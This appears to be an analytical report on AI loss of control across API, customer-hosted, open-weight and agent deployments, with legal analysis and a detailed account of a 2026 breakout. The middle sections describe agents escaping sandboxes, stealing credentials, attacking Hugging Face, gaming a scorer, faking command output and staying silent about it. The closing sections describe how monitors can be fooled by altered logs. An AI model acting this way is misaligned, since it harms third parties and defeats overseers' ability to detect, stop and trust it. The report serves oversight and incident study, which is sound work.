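This approach is applied to one copy at a time, so it doesn't account for the fact that nobody can stop all the copies, which would matter if they all had the same hidden fault. It also depends on evidence that the developer does not have. Somani and colleagues warn that open models are hard to monitor because people can use and modify them with little oversight. If 100,000 people ran agents on a published model, and one in 10,000 lost control of an agent each year, the developer might not hear of any of the ten losses a year.

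The middle position also helps interpret California's SB 53, which lists a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" as a route to catastrophe. A developer has no control over a downloaded copy, so for such a copy the phrase can only sensibly apply to the user. But the law does not define "user", which could mean the company that installed the model or a customer using that company's chatbot. If a customer tricks the chatbot into ignoring the company's rules, the model has arguably evaded one user by obeying another. It is better to read "user" as the company, which can shut the copy down, because otherwise every such trick would count as evasion.

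Most of a developer's duties under SB 53 apply before it releases a model. In AGORA's copy of the text, deploying a model includes making it available for others to modify and copy, so a large developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments by the time it releases the model. The developer's published framework must also explain how it secures model weights, but only "unreleased" ones.

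The most useful rule is to record publication, with its date, as the end of the developer's control over downloaded copies, but not as an incident. The other criteria then apply to each copy, with the user in the developer's place: whether the user can stop it, whether it has obtained its own computing power, and whether it has copied itself somewhere the user did not authorise. Users are the most likely to notice a loss of control. California's reporting system accepts reports from the public, so a user who lost control of a copy could report it to the state, but the law requires only developers to report.

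## What control means in API, customer-hosted and agent deployments

A developer that publishes a model's weights passes control of each copy to whoever runs it. In other deployments, several parties can hold different powers over the same system. For example, a shop that runs a chatbot on a rented model can switch off the chatbot but not the model.

The table shows who holds each power. The first three deployments differ in where the weights are. Anyone can build an agent on any of them, so the last column covers only the case where a company has built its agent on a model it reaches through an API.

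| Power | API | Customer-hosted | Open-weight | Agent built on an API |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Locate | Developer | Customer and its cloud provider | Each user for their own copies; nobody for all copies | Deploying company |
| Observe | Developer, in part | Customer | Each user or their cloud provider | Developer sees requests to the model; deploying company sees actions |
| Restrict | Developer | Customer; developer only by contract | Each user | Deploying company; user for any accounts they lent the agent |
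| Change | Developer | Developer supplies new versions; customer decides whether to install them | Each user for their own copies | Developer changes the model; deploying company changes the harness |
| Stop | Developer | Customer or its cloud provider | Each user for their own copies; nobody for all copies | Developer stops the model; deploying company stops the agent's software |

In the API column, "locate" means finding copies of the model, not customers, whom the developer may be unable to identify. When a cloud company sells access to another developer's model, as Microsoft does with OpenAI's, the cloud company holds some of these powers.

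A cloud provider appears under "locate" and "stop" for customer-hosted models because it owns the machines and can turn them off. The provider may not be able to see what the model is doing, so only the customer appears under "observe".

### APIs: knowing the account but not the user

A developer that offers its model through an API can stop the model completely or cut off one customer by cancelling their API key, a secret string of characters that identifies an account. But a key shows only which account a request came from, and the person using the key may have stolen it.

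In a lawsuit made public in January 2025, Microsoft accused a group of stealing keys from paying customers of its Azure OpenAI service, using them to make images that broke the service's rules, and selling the access to others. Microsoft said it discovered the misuse in July 2024 and revoked the group's access. It had been able to revoke access all along, but it first had to notice that someone else was making requests under its customers' names.

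Resellers can also open their own accounts. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers, including Moonshot AI, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to have more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The average of about 670 exchanges per account may not look unusual for a business customer. Anthropic said one network of resellers had managed more than 20,000 such accounts at once and mixed this traffic with requests from unrelated customers.

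Closing accounts one by one does little against a network like this. If a developer takes three days on average to find a fake account and the reseller needs an hour to replace it, the reseller keeps almost 99% of its capacity. The developer has to find what the accounts have in common, such as a payment method or a pattern of requests, and close them all at once.

Some contracts also limit what the developer can observe. OpenAI and Anthropic have both offered business customers "zero data retention" agreements, under which they do not store the customer's prompts and answers after processing them. In 2025, a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve records of its models' output for a copyright case. OpenAI said the order did not affect API customers with these agreements, because the company stored none of their content.

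A developer that has agreed not to keep a customer's logs can still run automatic filters on requests as they pass through, but it cannot search them later. Suppose a hospital discovers in October that an agent broke into its network in July. With logs from July, the developer could search for the hospital's name, but without them it may never learn whether its model was involved. Hospitals and law firms have good reasons to want these agreements, so banning them would be a mistake. However, a developer that signs one should not later cite a lack of records as evidence that nothing happened.

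The developer did not lose control of the model in any of these cases, because it could still have stopped every copy. Doing so would also have cut off honest customers, and the developer didn't know enough to stop only the dishonest ones.

### Whether a supplier can switch off a model on a government network

The dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department produced unusually detailed evidence about a customer-hosted model. The Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, through Anthropic's partners since March 2025. In autumn 2025 it asked Anthropic to permit all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts.

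The government first claimed that Anthropic could remotely disable its technology or alter Claude's behaviour "before or during ongoing warfighting operations", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit*. Emil Michael, the under secretary who wrote the Pentagon's risk assessment, also warned of hidden backdoors.

Anthropic claimed that it could not see, alter or switch off deployed models, and two of its executives supported this in sworn statements. They added that Anthropic cannot patch the model the way a software company patches a program. It has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test before approving.

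The government then changed its argument. In a declaration on March 17, Michael said it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter or shut off Claude, but in his next declaration, a week later, he discussed only the risk from new versions. The government eventually told the court in San Francisco that real-time access was not its "true concern". It now feared that Anthropic might deliver a new model with hidden sabotage.

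In August, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) records that Anthropic "undisputedly lacks any such access" to models on national security systems. She found no evidence that the Pentagon's existing tests would miss a sabotaged new version, and noted that the Pentagon decides when to install a new model.

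The finding about access rests on statements by Anthropic's executives, and nobody inspected the systems for the court. The finding is still much better evidence than Anthropic's filing alone, because the Pentagon controls the networks and had every reason to contradict Anthropic. The Pentagon was also auditing Anthropic's existing technology for malicious intrusions, and it did not claim that the audit had found any.

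A month later, the other court, the D.C. Circuit, reached a different result in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), upholding the Pentagon's decision by two to one. Anthropic (2026) had pointed out in its brief that this case concerned a separate law. At the May hearing, two of the judges suggested that the unpredictability of AI tools and the government's distrust of the supplier might be enough to justify the designation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail.

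This concern is compatible with Lin's finding. A model can refuse a task because of how its developer trained it, even if the developer has no connection to the deployed model. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with its partners and the government to fix the problem. Training gives a developer lasting influence over a model's behaviour, but this is not one of the five powers, because the developer can't adjust it after delivery. Anthropic could not switch off the model or its refusals on the Pentagon's networks.

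Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree. A rehearing could change whether the designation stands but is unlikely to change what is known about who can stop Claude.

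The evidence from San Francisco covers most of the powers:

- **Observe.** Claude Gov gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the monitor cannot intervene. Anthropic might still hear about a use from other people. Michael said that one of its executives had questioned an operation in conversation with a software vendor.
- **Restrict.** Anthropic's bans exist only in contracts, and it has no technical means of enforcing them. Michael said Anthropic had proposed that the Pentagon call it for permission to make an exception. Even under that arrangement, the model would have kept working if nobody called.
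- **Change.** Anthropic can offer a new model, but the Pentagon decides whether to install it.
- **Stop.** The Pentagon can remove the model. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reports that swapping one model for another on a classified network takes minutes, although retraining the people who rely on it takes much longer.

In other customer-hosted deployments, the developer could keep the power to stop the model by supplying software that contacts the developer every day and stops working if the licence has expired. This would be unacceptable on a classified network but might suit an insurance company. An investigator therefore needs the contract and a description of the network to determine who can stop the model, because the label "customer-hosted" is not enough.

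### An agent's actions can outlast its model

Control of an agent's model can be separate from control of its actions. Stix and colleagues distinguish an AI system's affordances, the resources and opportunities it has for affecting the world, from its permissions, the authorisations it has to use them. If an agent pays a company's bills, its access to the bank account is an affordance and its $500 spending limit is a permission. The company can withdraw either without changing or stopping the model. Stopping the model leaves both in place, so a script that the agent left running could keep making payments.

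If the agent has already sent a payment, only the bank or the recipient may be able to return the money. If it has changed a password, the owner stays locked out until someone resets it.

Suppose a travel company offers a booking agent that uses a developer's model through an API. A user asks the agent for a cheap flight to Lisbon and gives it access to a credit card and an airline account. At 9:00 the agent buys a non-refundable ticket for $400 and changes the password on the airline account. It also starts a script on the travel company's server that buys another ticket whenever the fare falls. By mistake, the script doesn't check whether the user already has a ticket.

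At 9:20 the developer's monitor flags the agent, and the developer cancels the travel company's key. The agent can no longer choose new actions, but the script runs without the model. It buys a ticket for $380 at 9:30 and another for $360 at 9:50. The travel company finds the script and stops it at 10:00.

| Party | What it can do | What it cannot do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer | Stop the model | See or end the script, or block the card |
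| Travel company | Find and end the script | Retrain the model, or freeze the card |
| User | Freeze the card and reset the airline password | See the script, or stop the model |

According to the developer's records, the agent is stopped from 9:20, yet the user loses another $740 after that. The user could have prevented this loss by freezing the card at 9:20, but nobody had told them anything was wrong. None of the three parties can cancel the tickets, because only the airline can do that. Each party used its own power correctly or could have done so, and the delay arose because the right party took time to find out.

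The order in which the parties controlling an agent act also matters. If the developer stops the model while the agent is rebooking a ticket, the agent may have cancelled the old ticket without buying the new one. When there is time, it is safer to withdraw the agent's access to money and accounts first, then end its scripts, and stop the model last. When the agent is doing serious harm, they should do all three at once and repair the unfinished work later.

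The travel company is best placed to coordinate this, because it can see the agent's actions and contact both the developer and the user. It should record every script, scheduled task and account the agent creates, and keep that record where the agent can't access it. The stop test for persistent agents should then cover everything in the record, as well as the agent's own requests to the model.

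### The EU's test of "manufacturer's control"

EU product liability law defines control differently. The EU's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, lets people claim compensation for harm from a defective product without proving that the manufacturer was negligent. It applies to products that companies place on the EU market or put into service from December 9, 2026. EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives the same date as the deadline for member states to implement the directive in national law.

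The directive covers software, including software that customers use over the internet, and a recital adds that the law should treat providers of AI systems as manufacturers. A product is within the "manufacturer's control" if the manufacturer adds or modifies a component, or authorises someone else to do so. It is also within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer "has the ability to supply software updates or upgrades", either itself or through a third party. These conditions are most naturally read as alternatives, so the ability to supply updates would be enough.

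A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by proving that a defect probably did not exist when the product went on the market. It cannot use this defence if the defect comes from software within its control, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. If a manufacturer keeps control after a sale, a court considers when the product left its control instead of when it went on the market.

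The directive's test gives quite different results from asking whether the developer can stop the model.

| Deployment | Within the developer's control under the directive? | Can the developer stop it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| API | Yes | Yes |
| Customer-hosted | Probably, if the developer can supply new versions | Depends on the contract and the network |
| Open-weight, released commercially | Arguably, if the developer can supply new versions | No |
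| Free and open-source, released non-commercially | The directive does not apply | No |
| Agent built on an API | Yes for the model; the deploying company controls the agent | Only the model |

An API is the simplest case because the developer can update the model for everyone at any time. If the developer does nothing after learning that the model gives dangerous medical advice, it can't escape liability by arguing that the model seemed safe at launch.

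For a customer-hosted model, the test depends on whether the developer can supply an update, not whether it can install one. If an EU hospital ran a model on the same terms as the Pentagon, the developer might control it under the directive without being able to see it, alter it or switch it off. The developer could argue that a newly trained model is a new product, not an update, and Anthropic's evidence that it cannot update Claude like ordinary software gives that argument some force. But "upgrades" is a broad word and could well cover a replacement model.

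The test, if applied literally to open weights, would leave a developer in control of thousands of copies it cannot find, just because it can publish a new version. But under the directive's recitals, a manufacturer should not be liable for a missing update when installing it was beyond its control, for example because the owner did not install one the manufacturer had supplied. A developer that publishes a fix is therefore in a much better position than one that knows about a fault and stays silent.

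The directive's start date may also cause disputes about open models. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026, before the directive began to apply. A European company that downloads them in January 2027 could argue that its copy is a new product. Moonshot could reply that it placed the model on the market once, in 2026. The directive defines placing on the market as the "first making available" of a product, which does not clearly settle whether each download counts as a separate placing.

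Free and open-source software is exempt only if its developer makes or supplies it outside the course of a commercial activity. A university group that publishes a model for anyone to use would normally be exempt. Charging nothing does not by itself exempt a company, because free supply counts as commercial under the directive if it is part of a business. Moonshot would probably not qualify, because it sells API access to the same model it lets people download. EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495* reproduces a recital that describes such software as free for users to access, use, modify and redistribute, so a licence that forbids certain uses could also make the exemption harder to claim. A manufacturer that builds an exempt model into a commercial product can still be liable for that product.

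Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies it commercially or puts it into service, becomes its manufacturer. Unless other safety rules set a threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee, and increases or changes the danger. Removing a model's safeguards increases the danger, but any careful developer would foresee it. The person who removes them might therefore avoid becoming the manufacturer because the developer foresaw the removal, which seems a poor result.

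The company that builds and offers an agent is its manufacturer, and the model is a component. That company and the model's developer can both be liable for the same harm, although the developer can defend itself by proving that the fault lay in the agent's design. The directive covers death, injury, and damage to property or data, with exceptions for property and data in professional use. The traveller in the example lost only money, so they would probably have to claim under another law. If the agent had deleted their family photographs, the directive could apply.

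Injured people can ask a court to order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company fails to, the court presumes that the product was defective. The duty covers evidence "at the defendant's disposal", which may not include logs that an API provider never kept. A zero-retention agreement could make a claim harder to prove, although courts can ease the burden of proof when a claim is excessively difficult to prove for technical reasons.

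### One definition with four tests

The same definition of control, the five powers over every running copy, can apply to all four deployments. It should not specify who must hold these powers, because that depends on the deployment. The EU's definition would be a poor substitute because a developer can satisfy it by offering an update even when nobody can stop the model. That definition is reasonable for deciding who should pay for a defect.

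The tests have to differ because the relevant evidence is in different hands:

- **API.** The developer should show that it can stop every copy and cut off any account within a stated time. If it cannot identify a user, it has an observation problem, but it has not lost control of the model.
- **Customer-hosted.** The customer should show that it can stop the model and that no copy has left the agreed systems. The developer's inability to switch it off is a term of the arrangement, not an incident.
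- **Open-weight.** The test applies to each user's copies, since the developer's control over them ended with publication.
- **Agent.** The deploying company should show that it can stop the agent and everything the agent has set running. Whoever runs the model needs a separate test for the weights.

More than one of these tests can apply to a deployment. If a bank runs an agent on a customer-hosted model, the deployment has to pass both the second and the fourth. The bank may be able to shut down the model in a minute but need a day to trace the agent's payments. The bank, the developer and the cloud provider should therefore agree before launch who will use each power and how quickly, and practise doing it.

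## The 2026 breakouts tested against the criteria

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 through a part of OpenAI's network that other agents had been misusing since May. Both companies and a team of outside investigators have published accounts detailed enough to test the criteria against dated events.

### From a missing file to a break-in

OpenAI meant these agents to work alone. Each ran in its own sandbox without direct internet access and got the software it needed from Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI hosted on its own network. Many agents shared one login to this store, according to OpenAI's technical report, published on August 26.

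On May 12, an agent in training needed a file that was missing from its task, so it left a note in the store: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day, other agents found notes like this and added their own, and the store became a message board. OpenAI had given the agents the login, so they didn't have to hack anything. By May 26, agents had also exploited a flaw in the store to reach the internet.

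The model behind most of the July attack was trained under these conditions. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, citing OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, dates the start of the model's training to June 11, when earlier models' messages were already in the store. OpenAI later found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for cheating and for probing the systems around them, and that both behaviors became more common as training went on.

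On June 26, agents taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, gained administrator rights over the store, and on July 4 their activity overloaded it. OpenAI rebuilt the store, wiped the messages and restarted the tests on July 7. A few minutes into July 8, less than two days after the rebuilt store went online, agents were using it to reach the internet again.

In each ExploitGym task, an agent must attack a program through a particular flaw and retrieve a secret string, called a flag. Some tasks are impossible because the flaw cannot be exploited. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198.

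Agents soon worked out how to calculate the flags without attacking the programs. But METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and reject flags obtained this way. OpenAI's scorer did neither, so the agents could have passed by submitting the calculated flags. Instead, hundreds of them worked on ways to fool the check they expected, and attacked Hugging Face largely to find information about it.

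On July 9, agents took over a sandbox that someone had rented from Modal, a cloud company, which gave them easier access to the internet. The next day one agent found Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. Early on July 11, an agent uploaded a malicious dataset that made a Hugging Face server reveal confidential data, and by that afternoon agents were running their own commands there. They eventually ran code on 41 of the workers that process Hugging Face's datasets, gained administrator-level access to one group of servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

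### Who noticed, who stopped it and who told the public

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (July 16, 2026) reports that the company's own AI-assisted monitoring detected the intrusion. Its staff fixed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced credentials without knowing whose agents had attacked them. They first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the providers' safeguards blocked requests containing real attack commands, so the staff ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on their own computers. skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* quotes the company's later count of about 17,600 recovered actions between July 9 and July 13.

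OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer checking whether the attack had affected its data. On July 19, OpenAI received an alert about a separate attack by its agents on its own research computers. While investigating, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored online. They told Hugging Face on July 20 and learned that it had already replaced two of the credentials because of the attack on its systems. Hugging Face's investigation had also turned up OpenAI's server name. OpenAI announced its responsibility on July 21.

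Hugging Face therefore detected and stopped the attack on its systems a week before anyone attributed it to OpenAI. Without the second attack on July 19, attribution might have taken longer, although Hugging Face already had the server name and might have traced it.

| From | To | Time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First known message on the board, May 12 | OpenAI's public attribution, July 21 | 70 days |
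| First confidential data taken from Hugging Face, July 11 | Last recovered attacker action, July 13 | About 2.4 days |
| First confidential data taken from Hugging Face, July 11 | OpenAI's discovery that its agents were probably responsible, July 20 | 9 days |
| Hugging Face's public notice, July 16 | OpenAI's public attribution, July 21 | 5 days |
| OpenAI's alert, July 19 at 12:03 UTC | First steps to stop the tests, 17:37 UTC | 5 hours 34 minutes |
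| OpenAI's public attribution, July 21 | OpenAI's and METR's reports, August 26 | 36 days |

The date OpenAI first noticed the problem is less clear. Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and getting onto the internet. On June 27, a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym test that was using the store as a message board and as a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that stopping the test was unnecessary.

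These people could presumably have had the test stopped, so the detection lag for the message board was at most 46 days, from May 12 to June 27. The other 24 of the 70 days were not due to slow detection alone, because OpenAI's staff had seen strong evidence and misjudged it. OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the message board. More alerts might not have helped without a change to the rule for responding to them.

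The delay on July 19 was shorter, but during it agents used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from OpenAI's storage service for them. This happened at 14:43, two hours and 40 minutes after the alert. OpenAI's new rule is to pause tests when staff cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. That rule would have required a pause by about 12:33 if the alert had counted as severe and reached the right people immediately.

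### What the outside investigators could check

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 agent transcripts, including the agents' raw chains of thought, and a copy of the main message board with more than 70,000 messages and files.

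METR reports that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% ran on the research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to customers. Three hours after the board's first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Someone who checked the store once a day could have found it empty one day and full of plans for cheating the next.

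The investigators also tested whether OpenAI had given them enough data. The roughly 285 transcripts they first had covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. After they pointed out the gap, OpenAI supplied a much larger set. The investigators then picked 100 messages at random, traced 93 to the exact action that had posted them, and matched six more to a likely agent. This is good evidence that few agents from the main board were missing.

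However, OpenAI restricted the investigation to June 26 through July 13, which left out the origins of the message board in May and the attack on OpenAI's computers on July 19. The investigators also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or its response. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, and it limited them to 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning. METR states that OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions, except where its report notes otherwise. It also admits that it made some decisions about the text partly to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting investigators.

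The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the analysis, even though agents running on the same model had joined the attack. It made mistakes that the investigators were slow to notice, and it often took the side of the agent whose transcript it was reading. The investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. The figure of 1,200 agents is more reliable than the figure of 700 or any claim about motives, because it rests mainly on a simple text search, while the others depend on the model's judgement.

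METR's findings on motives correct OpenAI's July notice, which described the agents as hyperfocused on finding a solution to the test. METR examined 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. About 60 were mainly looking for information about the scorer, and about 30 were mainly looking for solutions or other agents' transcripts, so guarding only the answer key would not have addressed the more common motive.

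The agents also tried to falsify their own records. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it evaluated, in which an agent had faked the result of a command. In one, the command should have printed "REAL", but the transcript shows "SPOOFTEST". All the fakes METR found were small, obvious tests, and the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer rather than people. But OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. Both statements could be true if the monitors use a different record from the one METR read, but neither OpenAI nor METR explains the difference. Until someone does, investigators should check an agent's transcript against network or cloud logs before relying on it.

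The agents' chains of thought were more reliable, because the agents reasoned openly about what they were doing and METR found no sign that they had altered this reasoning. Many wrote that the attack was outside their task. But a search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person to the cheating or hacking, and none did. A developer therefore has to read the agents' reasoning rather than rely on them to report what they are doing.

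### The attack on OpenAI's own computers

On July 19, agents escaped from a container on OpenAI's network, took over the machine hosting it and moved on to other machines. In a separate test the same day, agents running on a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the package store, and used them to regain administrator rights. Agents gained full administrator control of the servers that ran the store and read secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. They also made some internal systems potentially reachable from the internet.

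At 17:34, three minutes before staff began stopping the tests, agents solved one of the hacking tasks in the intended way, so someone who saw only the test results might have concluded that everything was working.

OpenAI says these events did not contribute to the attack on Hugging Face. But they matter more for the question of control, because these agents had broken into systems belonging to the company responsible for stopping them.

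### The four conditions

| Condition | Attack on Hugging Face | Attack on OpenAI's computers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copied weights | No sign | No sign, but unknown |
| Self-provisioned compute | Met | Met |
| Persistent agents | Partly met | Partly met |
| Open-weight release | No | No |

Neither OpenAI nor METR describes any copying of weights. This is only weak evidence that no weights were copied on July 19, because OpenAI does not give traffic totals in its report or say whether any of the 956 secrets gave access to weights. If data could have left at 10 megabytes a second, about 200 gigabytes could have left between the alert and the first steps to stop the tests. That is too little for an uncompressed trillion-parameter model, but enough for one already heavily compressed. OpenAI could settle the matter by publishing how much data left its research network that day.

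The agents clearly obtained computing power for themselves. They started programs on the rented sandbox at Modal and on Hugging Face's workers, and nobody with authority over those machines had agreed to it. As far as anyone has reported, the model kept running at OpenAI, so OpenAI could have ended the attack by cutting off the agents' access to the model. One of the programs on Hugging Face's workers checked for new instructions every five seconds. It would have kept checking after OpenAI cut off access, but would have received no new instructions.

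It is less clear whether the agents were persistent. Most were working on tests that OpenAI had started, so they had a task and an operator. The last agent action in OpenAI's published chronology came before the order to stop on July 19, so on this evidence the agents passed the stop test. But staff still had to clear up what the agents had left behind. On July 20, they removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, disabled 311 parts of the store that agents had used for messages, and shut down six programs.

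The agents' projects also outlasted the agents. METR describes one agent that was running out of budget and handed its notes to a new agent with the same task. The new agent went on to coordinate hundreds of others. Some agents set up scripts to report on the scorer after their own runs had ended. The agents that regained administrator rights on July 19 used what another model had left behind. If an operator had stopped every agent on July 13 but kept the contents of the store, the next group would still have had everything it needed.

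### The five powers

| Power | July 8 to 13 | July 19 and after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Locate | Partly lost: OpenAI did not know about the programs at Modal and Hugging Face | Mostly regained, but staff found another version of the model on July 29 |
| Observe | Held but not used | In use after the alert |
| Restrict | Lost | Lost at first, then regained by cutting network access on July 20 |
| Change | Held for the weights; agents altered part of the harness | Held for the weights, as far as anyone has reported |
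| Stop | Held but not used | Used from 17:37 UTC |

OpenAI reported shutting down all work on the research model's family by July 23, but six days later staff found and shut down one more saved version that had been getting little use. The company had missed this copy on its own systems, despite its executives' full attention and help from outside experts. An inventory of model versions therefore needs regular checks against what is running.

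OpenAI and some of the agents each had some power to change the system. OpenAI could retrain or replace the model, but these agents took over the part of their harness that carried out commands, which is how they faked results. A developer that corrects an agent by editing its harness needs to know that the agent is still using the edited version.

The attack wound down without OpenAI using its off switch. At about 01:30 UTC on July 12, many agents ended at the same moment, and all 11 main coordinators were gone by early that day. METR thinks an unexpected outside process probably killed them, but does not know what it was. Hugging Face, the victim, locked out the remaining agents on July 13.

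### Anthropic's false police tip

On October 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed some much smaller incidents in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies, and in most cases had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune and The Business Times reported that the tip was marked as spam and that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

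Based on what Anthropic has disclosed, these incidents meet none of the four conditions. Anthropic kept the power to stop the models, and it later restricted them by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations. But its restrictions had failed wherever Claude got around a limit, and its observation was slow. It took about two months to deal with the police tip, which was a single web form, whereas OpenAI connected its agents to a major break-in within nine days.

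Hundreds of agents overloaded a server and set off alarms at two companies, whereas one false tip looks like ordinary web traffic. Developers can therefore expect small, quiet actions to be among the slowest to detect, and the four conditions will not catch them. A developer can catch them by checking what its agents send to outside websites, especially through forms that require a statement of fact.

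### Loss of control or failed containment?

The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* matches the July attack to two of its indicators of loss-of-control risk. The first is unauthorised resource acquisition, because the agents had no legitimate reason to be on the open internet or Hugging Face's servers. The second is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system pursues a goal other than the one its developer intended. Both are signs of risk, so they support calling the attack a loss of control but don't settle the question.

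The attack also fits a warning that the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence gave just before it, in a preliminary report released on July 1. The panel warned that current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities (UN, 2026). At OpenAI, a rebuilt package store kept the agents off the internet for less than two days.

Others put more weight on the conditions OpenAI had created. Dubach argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that 17,600 actions "do not make a rogue AI", and separates what the models did from what the surrounding system permitted. OpenAI had given the agents impossible tasks, a shared login and a route out of their sandboxes. It had also switched off safeguards for the test, as Axios emphasises in *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). On this view, OpenAI contained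 the system poorly but could still switch it off at any time.

The strongest evidence for this view is that the shutdown worked once staff ordered it. But from July 8 to July 19, OpenAI's ability to shut the system down protected nobody, because OpenAI did not know there was anything to stop. On July 17, it was asking Hugging Face about an attack that its own agents had carried out.

The Institute for Security and Technology defines loss of control as a situation in which an operator can no longer constrain unwanted outcomes or return the system to a safe state. This definition is a closer test. OpenAI tried to return to a safe state on July 6 by rebuilding the store, but the attempt failed. It could still have reached one by leaving the tests switched off, as it eventually did. The failure was therefore temporary and partial, but it was more serious than a flaw in the sandbox, because for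 several days OpenAI lost control of what its agents were doing on other people's computers, even though it kept control of the model.

The July 19 attack came closer to a loss of control over the model itself. Agents had administrator rights on OpenAI's servers and held credentials for the tool that had raised the alert. If they had used those credentials to silence the tool, staff might not have known to stop the tests. OpenAI reports no such attempt, but METR and Redwood did not have the transcripts of the attack, so the public has only OpenAI's account of how close the agents came.

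## From warning signs to a finding: evidence, thresholds and who decides

The OpenAI staff who let a hacking test continue after the alert of June 27, 2026, made a serious mistake. But people have good reason to doubt alarms about rare events, because most such alarms are false.

### Why one alarm is weak evidence

Suppose a developer's agents carry out 10 million runs, and an agent leaves the developer's control in 10 of them. A monitor catches 90% of these departures and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other runs. It raises 9 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in 1,000 is true.

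The developer can improve these odds by checking each alarm against a second signal, such as the amount of data leaving its network. The table assumes that every signal has the same error rates and that the errors are independent.

| Signals that must agree | Real departures flagged | False alarms | Chance that a flagged run is real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One | 9 | 10,000 | 0.09% |
| Two | About 8 | 10 | 45% |
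| Three | About 7 | 0.01 | 99.9% |

Requiring more signals to agree also means missing more real departures. A developer that investigated only when three signals agreed would overlook almost three of the ten. It is better to check every alarm briefly and respond more drastically as more signals agree. Checking 10,000 alarms for ten minutes each would take one person most of a year, which is feasible for a large company.

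The 90% detection rate in this example is the hardest number to estimate, because a developer has few real departures to measure. It can instead hire people to attack the monitor. METR reports that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research finished three weeks of such attacks on OpenAI's monitoring in October 2026 and found several new vulnerabilities. A monitor may catch 90% of careless agents but far fewer of those that exploit its weaknesses.

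### Signals that fail together

A second signal adds much less evidence if the same harmless events trigger both monitors. Suppose 5% of the first monitor's false alarms come from routine backups, which always trigger the second monitor too. About 510 false alarms then remain after the second check instead of 10, and the chance that a run flagged by both monitors is a true case falls from 45% to under 2%.

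Two monitors give less protection if both read a log that the agent can alter. Two independent monitors would both miss a departure only 1% of the time, but an agent that edits their shared log can keep both from raising an alert. The developer would then see no alerts from either monitor and feel safer than it should.

Agents have already faked the results of commands in their transcripts on a small scale, during the July breakout. METR looked for subtler fakes and found none, but acknowledges that a good enough fake might leave no trace in the transcript. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, argues that developers should treat an agent's transcripts, reasoning and actions as untrusted input, and protect the recording systems, which are critical to security. Rein also thinks current AI systems are still fairly bad at hiding misbehaviour from human reviewers, so developers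 have time to put these protections in place before agents get better at hiding it.

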